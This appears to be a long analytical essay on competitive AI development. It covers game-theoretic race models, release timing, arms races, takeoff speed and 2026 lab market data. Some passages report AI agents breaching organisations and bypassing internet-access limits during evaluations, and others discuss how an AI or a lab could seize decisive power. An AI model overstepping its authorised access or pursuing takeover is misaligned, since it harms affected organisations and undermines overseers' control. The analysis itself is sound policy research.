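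Gan's main calculation fixes safety effort, so labs can go too fast but can't cut their safety work. If they could choose, they would move all the compute they use for customers into safety, because their payoff leaves out income from customers, which real labs depend on. The model therefore can't show whether competition makes labs neglect safety research, which was the main concern in Armstrong and colleagues' game.

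Gan's model also holds each lab's research share, and the share set by the common rule, constant throughout. AI Futures Project criticises rules that fix the share in this way because they add most of the time early, when AI is less capable, while a slowdown is most useful near the end. Most of the danger in the model comes in the last three months of a full-speed takeoff, so a rule that allowed fast progress at first and then slowed it sharply might be as safe as the 69-month rule and take less time.

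Gan's model leaves out foreign competitors, who could limit how long its three labs can delay. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. If delay is limited to 12 months, the best common rule with a constant research share leaves a 47 percent chance of disaster. That is 28 percentage points lower than in the race, compared with 69 points lower under the unrestricted rule.

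## Do rivals in an ordinary market or arms competition cut corners too?

The labs in Gan's model almost stop hurrying once the contest is removed, but the model leaves out customers and military threats. A company that sells AI can gain by releasing before its rivals even when no sale settles the competition. A state can fear falling behind even if it doesn't expect anyone to win. Both can leave other people to bear part of the harm they cause.

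### The gain from releasing first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that have each built an AI product without knowing whether it is safe. Each can release its product at once or test it for a period first. A safe product earns income in every period it is on sale. An unsafe one causes an accident, and the firm pays part of the damage and withdraws it. If one firm releases a safe product early and the other follows later, the early firm keeps more than half of the customers, but not all of them.

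Choi and colleagues give reasons for this head start. Early users supply data that improve the product, a lab with better models can use them to build the next ones faster, and customers don't like to switch once an assistant has learned their habits. They also cite economists who think the data advantage may be weak, for example when rivals can get similar data.

Suppose a safe product earns a firm without rivals 100 per period, an accident costs the firm 50, each product has a 70 percent chance of being unsafe, and tests catch every flaw. (The numbers are invented, but the formulas come from Choi and colleagues.) Releasing a product untested then loses 5 on average, because 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5, so a firm without rivals would test first.

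Suppose that an early firm keeps 70 percent of the customers. The extra 20 points of market share are worth 20, but only if both products turn out to be safe, because if only the rival's product is unsafe, the firm has the whole market in the second period anyway. When the two products' flaws are independent, both are safe 9 percent of the time, so the head start is worth 1.8 on average. That is less than the expected loss of 5, so both firms wait. When the products share all their flaws, both are safe 30 percent of the time, so the head start is worth 6 and both firms release without testing.

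The more alike the products are, the stronger the pressure to rush. Many AI products are adaptations of a few underlying models, and Choi and colleagues expect them to inherit the same faults. A firm whose product is safe can then expect its rival's to be safe too, and to have to compete for customers. Similarity also removes the reward for reliability, because a firm can never be the only one with a safe product if all the products have identical flaws. With independent flaws, it has a 21 percent chance of being the only one.

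Firms can also end up rushing just because each expects the other to. If the correlation between their flaws is 0.5, the head start is worth 3.9, which isn't enough to justify an expected loss of 5 for a firm that releases alone. But if the rival releases too, the firms split the market and the accident costs, so each expects to lose only 2.5, and releasing is worthwhile. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out". If both firms waited, both would be better off and neither would want to release alone.

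### When firms wait for each other

A firm can also learn from a rival's early release. If their products share flaws, the firm can wait to see whether the rival has an accident before deciding what to do, without taking the risk itself. This can make firms want to release after their rivals instead of before them.

Here is what a firm earns on average when the products share all their flaws. In the second row, the early firm keeps only 55 percent of the customers, and tests miss one flaw in ten:

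| | Both wait | Both release early | It releases, rival waits | It waits, rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big head start, perfect tests | 15.0 | 12.5 | 16.0 | 9.0 |
| Small head start, imperfect tests | 11.7 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 13.5 |

In the first row, releasing early is better whatever the rival does, although both firms would earn more by waiting. In the second row, both would earn more by releasing early, but each does better by waiting whatever the rival does. An early release shows both firms for certain whether the technology is safe, which is worth more to them than the average loss of 5, but each would rather the other released and took the loss.

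Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only by the standard of the firms' joint profits. If both firms in the second row release early, the chance of an accident is 70 percent. If they wait, it is about 13 percent, because an accident then happens only when the product is unsafe and at least one firm's tests miss the flaw. People outside the firms may well prefer the delay. Choi and colleagues show that if an accident does enough damage, and the two periods matter about equally, society does best when neither firm releases early.

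Choi and colleagues find that when an accident costs a firm as much as a safe product earns in a period, firms rush moderately risky products but wait too long to release riskier ones. If a product has more than a 73 percent chance of being unsafe, no firm releases it early, with or without competition.

All this learning requires an accident that people notice and that a firm can end by withdrawing the product. A faulty chatbot fits those conditions much better than a system that has escaped its developer's control.

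### Who pays for the accident

A firm may also skip tests when it has no rivals. If the chance that its product is unsafe is 60 percent instead of 70, an untested release earns 10 on average (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50), so a monopolist would release it immediately. If each accident does 500 of damage, the firm loses only 50 and other people bear the other 450. Stafford and Trager give a real example of harm that spread far beyond a system's owners. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, stock-trading algorithms drove a wave of selling that briefly destroyed more than a trillion dollars of wealth.

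Liability law can make firms take account of this harm. The best amount of liability is less than the full damage, because a firm doesn't receive the full benefit of its product. Suppose a safe product earns the firm 100 and is worth another 100 to customers. By Choi and colleagues' formula, a firm that would do 500 of damage should pay 250. It then bears half the harm and receives half the benefit, so it makes the choice that is best overall.

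Liability can also stop a race. In the example with a big head start and identical flaws, increasing the cost of an accident from 50 to anything above 60 makes both firms wait. But a firm can't pay more than it owns, so if an accident could do more damage than the firm is worth, raising its legal liability doesn't change its decision.

Reputation has a similar limit, since a firm can lose at most all of its customers. Customers also have more reason to pay for an AI that doesn't make mistakes in their own work than for one that doesn't harm strangers.

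Choi and colleagues suggest two further remedies. Governments could reduce the head start by supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They could also make AI systems less alike by giving academic researchers more computing power and data. The first remedy may undermine the second, because companies that build on the same open-weight model will share its flaws. Where neither remedy is enough, Choi and colleagues think that direct regulation based on risk assessments, such as the EU's AI Act, may be justified.

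### Sharing a market that could kill everyone

Firms in Choi and colleagues' model can survive their accidents. Polborn studies players who might kill everybody, and he points out that his formula can also set each player's share of the technology's benefits. His example with a 42 percent chance of catastrophe can therefore describe two companies dividing a market, but only one in which small advantages matter enormously. His formula gives much lower risks when decisiveness is lower. The whole market is again worth a tenth as much as survival:

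| Decisiveness | Market share of a player whose technology is 10% stronger | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 2% |
| 3 | 57% | 7% |
| 30 | 95% | 42% |

In the first row, market shares are proportional to strength, and the players still accept some risk of extinction. Suppose survival is worth 10,000 to each player and the market is worth 1,000. A player that loosens its restrictions enough to make its technology 1 percent stronger gains a quarter of a percentage point of the market, worth 2.5. It keeps loosening them until the expected loss from the extra danger equals that gain, which happens when the total risk is about 2 percent. Its rival does the same, so they still split the market evenly, and the danger lowers each player's expected payoff by about half the value of its market share.

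Complete recklessness by everyone is also an equilibrium, whatever the decisiveness, but the table shows the safest one.

In Polborn's model, players can make their technology stronger for free by restricting it less. He expects that if strength also cost money, as it always does in military competition, even a very decisive contest might not push them to make the technology as strong as possible.

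### Why an arms race can stop

Most theories of arms races have no finish line, and many have no prize either. *Arming and Arms Races*, a 2011 draft by the political scientist James Fearon, adds the option of war. In each period, two states decide whether to pay for another unit of weapons. Each then sees what the other has built and decides whether to attack. Weapons accumulate, and a state's chance of winning a war rises smoothly with its share of the weapons. The winner takes over the loser, but as long as nobody attacks, both states keep their income.

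In one of Fearon's examples, conquering the other state would raise a state's income by 80 percent, and a unit of weapons costs half of one period's income. If both states have two units and only one builds a third, that state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war. That is just high enough to make an attack worthwhile, so neither state can safely stop at two. If both have three units, building a fourth gives a state only a 57 percent chance, which isn't enough. Both states therefore stop at three units, without a treaty or a winner.

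The race stops because each additional unit changes the balance less than the one before. If decisiveness doubles, the states are safe only at six units each. Building that many from nothing costs so much that they would rather fight immediately at even odds. States also need more weapons to feel safe if a rival can build more before they notice.

A state can join an arms race without wanting conquest. Fearon also models a race between a state that wants territory and one that only wants to be left alone. If the race ends peacefully, the peaceful state has at least as many weapons as its rival, because it has to deter an attack and its rival doesn't. In one example, there is an 88 percent chance in the first period that the peaceful state builds and its rival doesn't, which ends the race.

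Greater decisiveness, which scholars of international relations call an advantage for offence, may not always be bad, though it seems clearly so in this model. Fearon (2018) returned to the problem in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* with another model, in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Trager (2024) extends that model in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* and argues that a greater advantage for offence can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions.

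### Weapons nobody has tested

The states in Fearon's 2011 model can't cut corners, because their weapons always work. But we can use his formula to see how much a state would lose by testing a new weapon while its rival fields one immediately. If both have three units and the rival adds a fourth, the chance that the state still testing wins a war drops from 50 to 43 percent. If both have 30 units and the rival adds one, it drops only to 49 percent. The pressure to skip tests should therefore ease as arsenals grow.

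That may not be true of AI. Stafford and Trager expect AI research to keep bringing new abilities, and they think progress may speed up past some tipping point. They accept that building more of an existing weapon brings diminishing returns. One more ship matters little when each side has a hundred, and a country that can already destroy its enemy after being attacked has no military need to be able to do it twice.

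If each generation of AI doubles the strength of a country's forces, then by Fearon's simplest formula a country one generation behind has a one-third chance of winning, whether its rival has the second generation or the tenth. A country that falls a generation behind by pausing to test is therefore at the same disadvantage late in the race as early on.

Fearon's 2011 model also assumes that each state can count the other's weapons at the end of every period, but nobody can count AI capabilities the way they can count missiles. The states in the model respond only to current stockpiles. Stafford and Trager object that this rules out agreements in which each side holds back because the other would punish it for cheating. The model may be too pessimistic about AI on this point, although punishment would still require some way to detect cheating.

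Armies have their own reason to test, because the side that uses a targeting system suffers much of the harm if it fails in battle. That side suffers a smaller share if the system raises a false alarm and starts a war that both sides lose. Testing also doesn't remove every danger. Stafford and Trager note that an AI that makes it easier to destroy another country's nuclear forces could encourage a first strike even if it worked perfectly.

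### What the laboratories did in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards, but it changed this policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new rule makes sense in Polborn's model, where a player who isn't the most reckless can't reduce the danger by holding back. But a company that wanted to protect its income could have written the same rule, so the policy doesn't show which reason mattered. Two weeks before it took effect, the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic, writing that its staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Choi and colleagues cite his letter as evidence of pressure to give safety a lower priority, but the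 passage they quote doesn't mention competitors.

OpenAI held back several times in the following months. In July, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

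A longer interruption followed in September, after one of OpenAI's agents got around limits on internet access during training. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Two days after that report, Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon.

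A company that believed a few weeks' lead would decide the race would find these delays very hard to accept. But they are compatible with strong competition. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm that finds a flaw in its product doesn't release it, however large its head start, because it expects to pay for an accident. Competition affects the earlier decision about whether to test at all. So we can infer from OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra that it ran tests and acted on the results, but not whether it would have tested for longer without rivals.

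OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful. Senator Josh Hawley had already opened an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026). Fear of regulation, fear for its reputation or real concern about the models could each have led to the pause. The record is selective because companies announce their pauses but rarely disclose skipped tests.

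At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Similar failures at two rivals fit Choi and colleagues' assumption that AI products share their flaws, though two cases are little evidence. But in their model, testing before release is harmless. Here the evaluations caused harm, so postponing a release to run more tests doesn't necessarily make anyone safer.

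A lab that postpones a release doesn't necessarily give up its head start either. If it can use the model for its own research in the meantime, it can lose sales and still pull ahead. On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October 2026).

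## Does a fast takeoff imply a single prize, and a gradual one shared rewards?

AI companies may accept a few weeks' delay today, but many people who expect a fast takeoff think a lead of a few months could decide the outcome of the race once the takeoff begins.

Bostrom gives the best-known argument that such a lead could become a decisive strategic advantage. According to an online summary of the relevant chapter of his book, *Superintelligence* (2020), a project that reached superintelligence months before any other could have enough time to suppress its rivals and become a "singleton", a single power that nobody can challenge.

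To get from a fast takeoff to a single prize, one has to accept four premises:

- The takeoff is short compared with the leader's head start.
- Rivals can't copy, steal or buy the advance in that time.
- The leader's better AI quickly brings it economic or military power.
- The leader uses that power, and its rivals can't stop or deter it.

### A six-month head start

Suppose Lab A starts its takeoff six months before Lab B, and both follow the same path. During the takeoff, an AI's ability doubles ten times, which makes it about a thousand times better. (The numbers are invented.)

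If the takeoff lasts three months, ability doubles every nine days. Lab A finishes three months before Lab B starts, and during that gap its AI is a thousand times better than Lab B's. If the takeoff lasts ten years, ability doubles once a year. Lab A's six-month lead then equals half a doubling, so its AI is about 41 percent better than Lab B's at any given moment.

To turn these ratios into chances of winning, we can use the rule from Polborn's model, in which a lab's odds equal the ratio of the two strengths raised to the power of decisiveness:

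| | Three-month takeoff | Ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A's position when Lab B starts | Finished three months earlier | One twentieth of the way through |
| Largest ratio between the two AIs | 1,024 | 1.4 |
| Lab A's chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1 | 99.9% | 59% |
| Lab A's chance of winning at a decisiveness of 10 | Over 99.9% | 97% |

In the three-month takeoff, Lab A wins almost regardless of decisiveness. In the ten-year takeoff, the result depends on decisiveness, and a six-month lead can still nearly guarantee a win.

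The size of the lead matters as much as the speed of the takeoff. If Lab A started nine days ahead in the three-month takeoff, its AI would be only twice as good as Lab B's while both were improving, and it would have a 67 percent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1.

A ten-year takeoff may also speed up towards the end. If five of the ten doublings came in the last year, a six-month lead in that year would equal two and a half doublings. Lab A's AI would be 5.7 times as good as its rival's, and the lab's chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1 would rise from 59 to 85 percent.

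### Can one project pull so far ahead?

Bostrom expects a fast takeoff because of what he calls the crossover, the point after which an AI does most of the work of improving itself. But in the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (2014), her reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace points out that most of the progress before the crossover comes from outside the leading project, which suggests that its rivals are advancing at a similar pace.

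The economist Robin Hanson has long criticized the idea that one project could suddenly leave everyone behind, which he and others call "foom". *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces his description of the scenario, in which a small team finds a powerful innovation in AI design, keeps it secret, and within days to months outgrows the rest of the world economy. Hanson says this sounds like a comic-book plot about a super-villain. He gives fifteen reasons to doubt it, including that AI designs had mattered only modestly in 60 years of research, and that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses.

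Hanson argues more broadly that innovation mostly happens in small steps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he gives the example of railway locomotives. The speed or efficiency of the best locomotive has risen fairly smoothly since the early nineteenth century, and the biggest jumps account for a small part of the total. He accepts that AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at Go, was a jump, but thinks it was no bigger than others in the history of computing. He also said human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That looks much too long now, but progress can be faster than he expected and still come in small steps.

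Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated foom with Hanson, replies that small steps in technology can have sudden effects. Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss several examples in a written debate from 2021. An hour before scientists in Chicago achieved the first nuclear chain reaction, their pile was almost critical. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of what makes a human brain work, but they have far less than 10 percent of humanity's effect on the world.

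Christiano answers that the usefulness of AI should rise more smoothly, because developers will be trying to make every system useful, whereas evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. Hanson argues that humans overtook other primates mainly by sharing culture, which may have needed only a small difference in brains.

Even if Yudkowsky is right about thresholds, a single prize requires one lab to cross the threshold well before the others. Labs that use similar methods and hardware might cross it within weeks of each other, and the world would then change suddenly without any one lab in control.

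### Copying and stealing

A leader might also lose its advantage through theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes American frontier AI research as vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, especially by China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, shares this worry. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he thinks American work on AI safety would be mostly irrelevant if someone stole the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a human-level AI.

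In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson argues that technologies rarely advance in big jumps, rarely improve abilities across the board, and, if powerful, rarely stay secret within a single project, so a technology that does all three is even rarer.

A theft is worth more in a fast takeoff. After 30 days of the three-month takeoff, Lab A's AI is ten times better than at the start, so Lab B could gain six months of work and a tenfold improvement by stealing it in one night. The usual reply is that a fast takeoff leaves no time to steal anything. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. Lab B would also need enough chips to run the stolen model, and it would fall behind by another factor of two for every nine days it spent getting the model to work.

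### Turning a better AI into power

In the discussion under Katja Grace's notes, Christiano estimates how much a small project would have to improve. A project with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times more productive would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and at 10,000 times it would produce only a modest fraction of world output.

Another reader replies that the project wouldn't need to outproduce the world, because it could gain control of key targets such as armies, or steal wealth faster than others created it. Christiano thinks AI is better suited to productive work than to war. He thinks governments would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company would be to start stealing the world's wealth without serious repercussions.

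New inventions also take time to build. Rendall and his co-authors mention sceptics who point out that even the most brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. Yudkowsky accepts a version of this for today's AI. He says researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the time goes on bureaucracy. But he expects this delay to last only until an AI can get around the bureaucracy.

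The readers also argue about the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires. One says it proves that a few hundred people with better technology can defeat millions, and points out that it happened twice. Others reply that European diseases killed many of the defenders and that many local people joined the Spanish side. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now directs the AI Futures Project, answers that an AI would have human allies too, and that it might advise one side in a world war and end up in charge.

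The Spanish succeeded partly because many of the empires' subjects wanted to overthrow their rulers, so the example is better evidence about divided societies than about technology. We can't tell from it how large a technological lead would be enough by itself.

### Using the lead, or losing it first

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't use them to take over the world. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander says that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, before it had a bomb. The United States instead gave up its advantage and accepted the Cold War. Alexander thinks a country with superintelligence would be more tempted to use its advantage, because it might be able to change a rival's government without bloodshed.

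It isn't clear that an attack would have worked. One reader in Grace's group notes that the Soviet Union survived huge losses of territory, soldiers and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. Another reader thinks the United States would have refused an even chance of world domination or destruction, but that an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it.

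A rival may also act before the leader finishes. Alexander imagines Russia learning that the United States will have nuclear weapons within a year. Russia would have to surrender or try something desperate to destroy the American programme.

We can write the rival's choice as a simple comparison. Suppose a state values its independence at 1 and domination by the leader at 0. If nobody interferes, the leader gains a decisive advantage with probability *p*. Sabotage would stop it with probability *q* and cost the state *c* in retaliation. The state should attack if

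*p* × *q* > *c*.

If *p* is 0.6, *q* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.2, the state gains 0.3 and loses 0.2 by attacking, so it attacks. The leader's chance of the prize then falls from 60 percent to 30 percent. If *p* were below 0.4, the state would not attack. A leader could protect itself by convincing its rivals that it won't gain a decisive advantage, for example by letting them inspect its work.

A fast takeoff is harder to sabotage, because it may be over before anyone notices. But a rival that expects a fast takeoff has a reason to strike before it begins. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear were unjustified.

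Nuclear weapons may also limit what the leader can win. Some analysts worry that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon's reply that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures. If he is right, a leader might become far richer than its rivals yet be unable to conquer them.

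### When takeoff speed cancels out

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein combine the head start with the speed of attack and defence. In their model, the first AI to complete its takeoff prepares an attack on all others. A second AI starts its takeoff later and prepares a defence. The first AI's attack is ready after

takeoff time + attack time,

and the second AI's defence is ready after

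lag + takeoff time + defence time.

There is a single winner if the attack time is shorter than the lag plus the defence time. Takeoff time doesn't affect this condition because it appears on both sides and cancels out.

In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the average lag is 60 units of time, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3, so a single winner is almost certain. In another, the lag is 15, an attack takes 30 and a defence still takes 3. The chance of a single winner is about 0.3 percent, even though the second AI started later. They think the lag will probably shrink as more projects compete. They also suggest that computer networks are easier to attack than defend when both sides spend little, but that defence may gain the advantage as spending rises.

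Takeoff speed cancels out only because the authors assume that both AIs take equally long to take off and that the other times stay fixed. A faster takeoff would probably produce a more capable AI before its rival was ready, and that AI might attack sooner. The authors also count a takeoff as over once an AI acts on its own and can plan an attack or a defence, which could happen long before it far exceeds human ability. Still, they show that a fast takeoff can end with several powers if they are close together in the race and can defend themselves quickly.

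### Can a gradual takeoff have a single winner?

According to the online summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expected progress to accelerate after the crossover, which would improve the frontrunner's chances of dominating its rivals even in a slower takeoff.

Kokotajlo developed this idea in 2019, then corrected it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage.) By a soft takeoff, he meant something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. His original argument had three main steps:

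1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could probably have conquered the world.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years should be enough.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today, and an AI project could keep one by hoarding its discoveries.

He later realised that the third step was wrong, because a lead measured in years shrinks when everyone speeds up. Suppose a lab has 90 secret ideas and its rival discovers 30 ideas a year, so the lab is three years ahead. If AI lets the rival discover ideas ten times faster, the rival can catch up in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the lab would need 900 secrets.

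If all labs kept all their ideas secret, the leader would speed up too, and its lead would stay at three years. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap in seconds stays the same. If most new ideas are public, though, the leader's own secrets account for only a small part of everyone's progress. He compares the public ideas to a strong wind pushing both cars, which dramatically shrinks the gap in seconds.

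A commenter asked whether power might depend on the number of secret ideas instead of the length of the lead in years. The argument would still fail, because a 30-year lead at the old pace amounts to 900 ideas, and the lab has only 90.

Kokotajlo still thinks a soft takeoff could produce a single winner if one company did a large share of the important research (his guess is 30 percent). He imagines a company gaining control of its own government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, without having to fight it. He says he is confused about how to reconcile his model with the many sudden takeovers in history.

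Christiano expects broad competition for two main reasons. First, before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that has almost as much effect on economic growth and military power. The extremely capable AI will therefore enter a world that already has many strong AIs. Second, projects that trade should grow faster, because a project that keeps its discoveries to itself has less to exchange for other companies' innovations, chips and energy.

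Christiano makes an exception for major powers. In a comment that Kokotajlo quotes, he agrees that a large country could pull ahead technologically and "eventually be able to win a war handily", and that this would take less time if progress accelerated. He also isn't certain that the takeoff will be gradual. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Christiano's estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff as about one in three.

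Cotton-Barratt and Ord also expect slow takeoffs to preserve something closer to the existing balance of power, but only "in the short term". A takeoff that lasts decades leaves plenty of time for that balance to shift.

The AI Futures Project now proposes removing the secrecy that Kokotajlo's argument depends on. Its 2026 plan, *AI 2040*, recommends great openness about AI research between the United States and China to prevent a race, according to Lawfare's interview with Kokotajlo. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan also calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040.

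### How a small lead can snowball

A company can also come to dominate a gradual takeoff without a secret breakthrough, if success makes further success easier. According to Kokotajlo, the leader could attract more investors and better researchers, get more data from its larger number of users, and lobby for regulations that keep smaller rivals out.

Suppose two firms have 52 and 48 percent of a market. Each year, they spend their income on improving their products, and the ratio of their market shares equals the ratio of their spending raised to the power of decisiveness. The larger firm's share then develops as follows:

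| Decisiveness | Now | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 52% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| 1.2 | 52% | 62% | 96% |

In every year of this example, a slightly better position pays only slightly more, so the payoff is continuous. But when decisiveness is above 1, each year's advantage leads to a bigger one the next year, and the leader eventually takes nearly everything. When decisiveness is below 1, the smaller firm catches up.

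A model of a single year can therefore mislead us about a gradual takeoff. At a decisiveness of 1.2, the firms seem to share the market fairly evenly for the first ten years, but ten years later the larger one has a near-monopoly.

The model leaves out new competitors and copying, either of which could stop the process. Governments could also stop it, and they have much longer to act than in a fast takeoff. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues that competition policy will be critical for spreading the benefits of AI, and that without it inequality could far exceed anything people have experienced. But if the dominant company has already gained influence over the government, as in Kokotajlo's scenario, the government may not use competition policy against it.

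### Four combinations

Either kind of takeoff can go with either kind of prize:

| | Single prize | Shared rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | A lab six months ahead completes a three-month takeoff, and nobody can steal its AI, sabotage it or deter it | Several labs are days apart, or each can build a defence before another's attack is ready |
| Gradual takeoff | A firm with a small lead reinvests its income until it has nearly the whole market, or a major power pulls ahead of all others | Many companies and countries adopt the technology, as with electricity and cars |

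A fast takeoff still makes a single prize more likely, because a given head start gives a larger advantage and rivals and governments have less time to respond. But in choosing a payoff rule for a race model, the gap between the leader and its rivals and the leader's ability to use its advantage each matter as much as takeoff speed.

Alexander thinks AI is a real race only if the takeoff is fast. In Astral Codex Ten, he compares nuclear weapons, which a country either had or didn't, with stealth bombers. When the United States built stealth bombers, its rivals still had planes that were only slightly worse.

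### What if the winner loses control?

Alexander also doubts that the winner of a fast takeoff would get anything. If an AI went from slightly above human ability to godlike power overnight, its developers would have no chance to find and fix problems along the way. He says that everyone he knows who believes in fast takeoffs also expects disaster. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that a country that built superintelligence might hope to dominate the others, but the AI could end up dominating all of them.

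This reduces the reward for coming first. The invented payoffs are the same as before: 1 for a safe win, 0 for a rival's safe win and −4 for a disaster. If the chance of disaster, *p*, is the same whoever wins, coming first is worth 1 − *p* more than coming second. The difference is 0.8 at a 20 percent chance of disaster, 0.05 at 95 percent and zero if disaster is certain. At 95 percent, a lab wouldn't race if the effort of racing reduced its payoff by more than 0.05.

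A pause also becomes easier to agree on. With these payoffs, building the AI has a negative expected value once the chance of disaster exceeds 20 percent, so a lab that trusts the others to wait does better by waiting too.

But labs may disagree about who can control the AI. Suppose a lab thinks that its own AI has a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster, and that its rival's is certain to cause one. Winning is then worth 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 to the lab, and losing is worth −4. The difference is 0.5, the same as if both AIs had a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster, so the lab has just as much reason to race. It races to prevent its rival's disaster. Alexander thinks it makes some sense for careful developers to try to come first if somebody learns how to make AI safe, but he would prefer everyone to cooperate on using the solution.

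He also thinks the prize is overrated even if the AI stays under control, because he expects superintelligence to create so much wealth that any winner who wasn't a sadist could easily give everyone a good life. In the race game, the loser would keep nearly as much as the winner. When the loser keeps at least 98 percent, two equal labs take full precautions even at a decisiveness of 100. A fast takeoff could then make a small lead decisive without leading either lab to take fewer precautions.

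For this to work, the racers have to believe before the race is over that the winner will share. A company's shareholders might accept a share of enormous wealth. A government that fears conquest is unlikely to trust a rival's generosity, and if it expects that losing the race means losing everything, it will race just as hard even if it is wrong.

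## Which payoff structure does the AI competition of 2026 resemble?

Up to November 2026, the contest among the leading American labs resembled a market with shifting shares more than a race for a single prize. Leads were short-lived, rivals matched each other's prices, and the revenues of the two largest companies grew at the same time. The main reason to doubt that this will last is that AI does a growing share of AI research, which could make future leads more valuable.

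### How long a lead lasts

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024, and 16 more models had taken the lead by June 2026. These 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

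The number 17 makes the lead look more contested than it was, because labs often overtook their own models. Based on the company Epoch AI lists for each model, the lead passed to a different company only nine times. OpenAI held the lead for about 80 percent of the time between February 2024 and June 2026, including runs of 180, 200 and 216 days.

Rivals could still close a gap quickly. Since September 2024, the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, or about one point every 26 days. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it led every other company's best model by 5.8 points, or about five months of progress at that pace. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 drew level 47 days later. It scored 0.8 points higher, but that is well within the margin of error, and an earlier edition of the index puts it slightly behind.

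In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days of one another, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic cut the price of its top model by a fifth, and OpenAI charged the same price for GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leading models tied on Artificial Analysis's index unless Anthropic's ran at its maximum setting.

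Developers further behind also stay fairly close to the leaders. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, and by seven on average. In July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached a score that an American model had first passed about four months earlier. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with open weights, was about seven months behind in June. Open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail by a year or less, and Epoch AI infers that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage if its models stopped improving.

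### What second place earns

In 2025, OpenAI earned almost three times as much as Anthropic. In 2026, Anthropic overtook it:

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13 billion | 26% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.2 billion | $12.4 billion | 57% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion | 63% |

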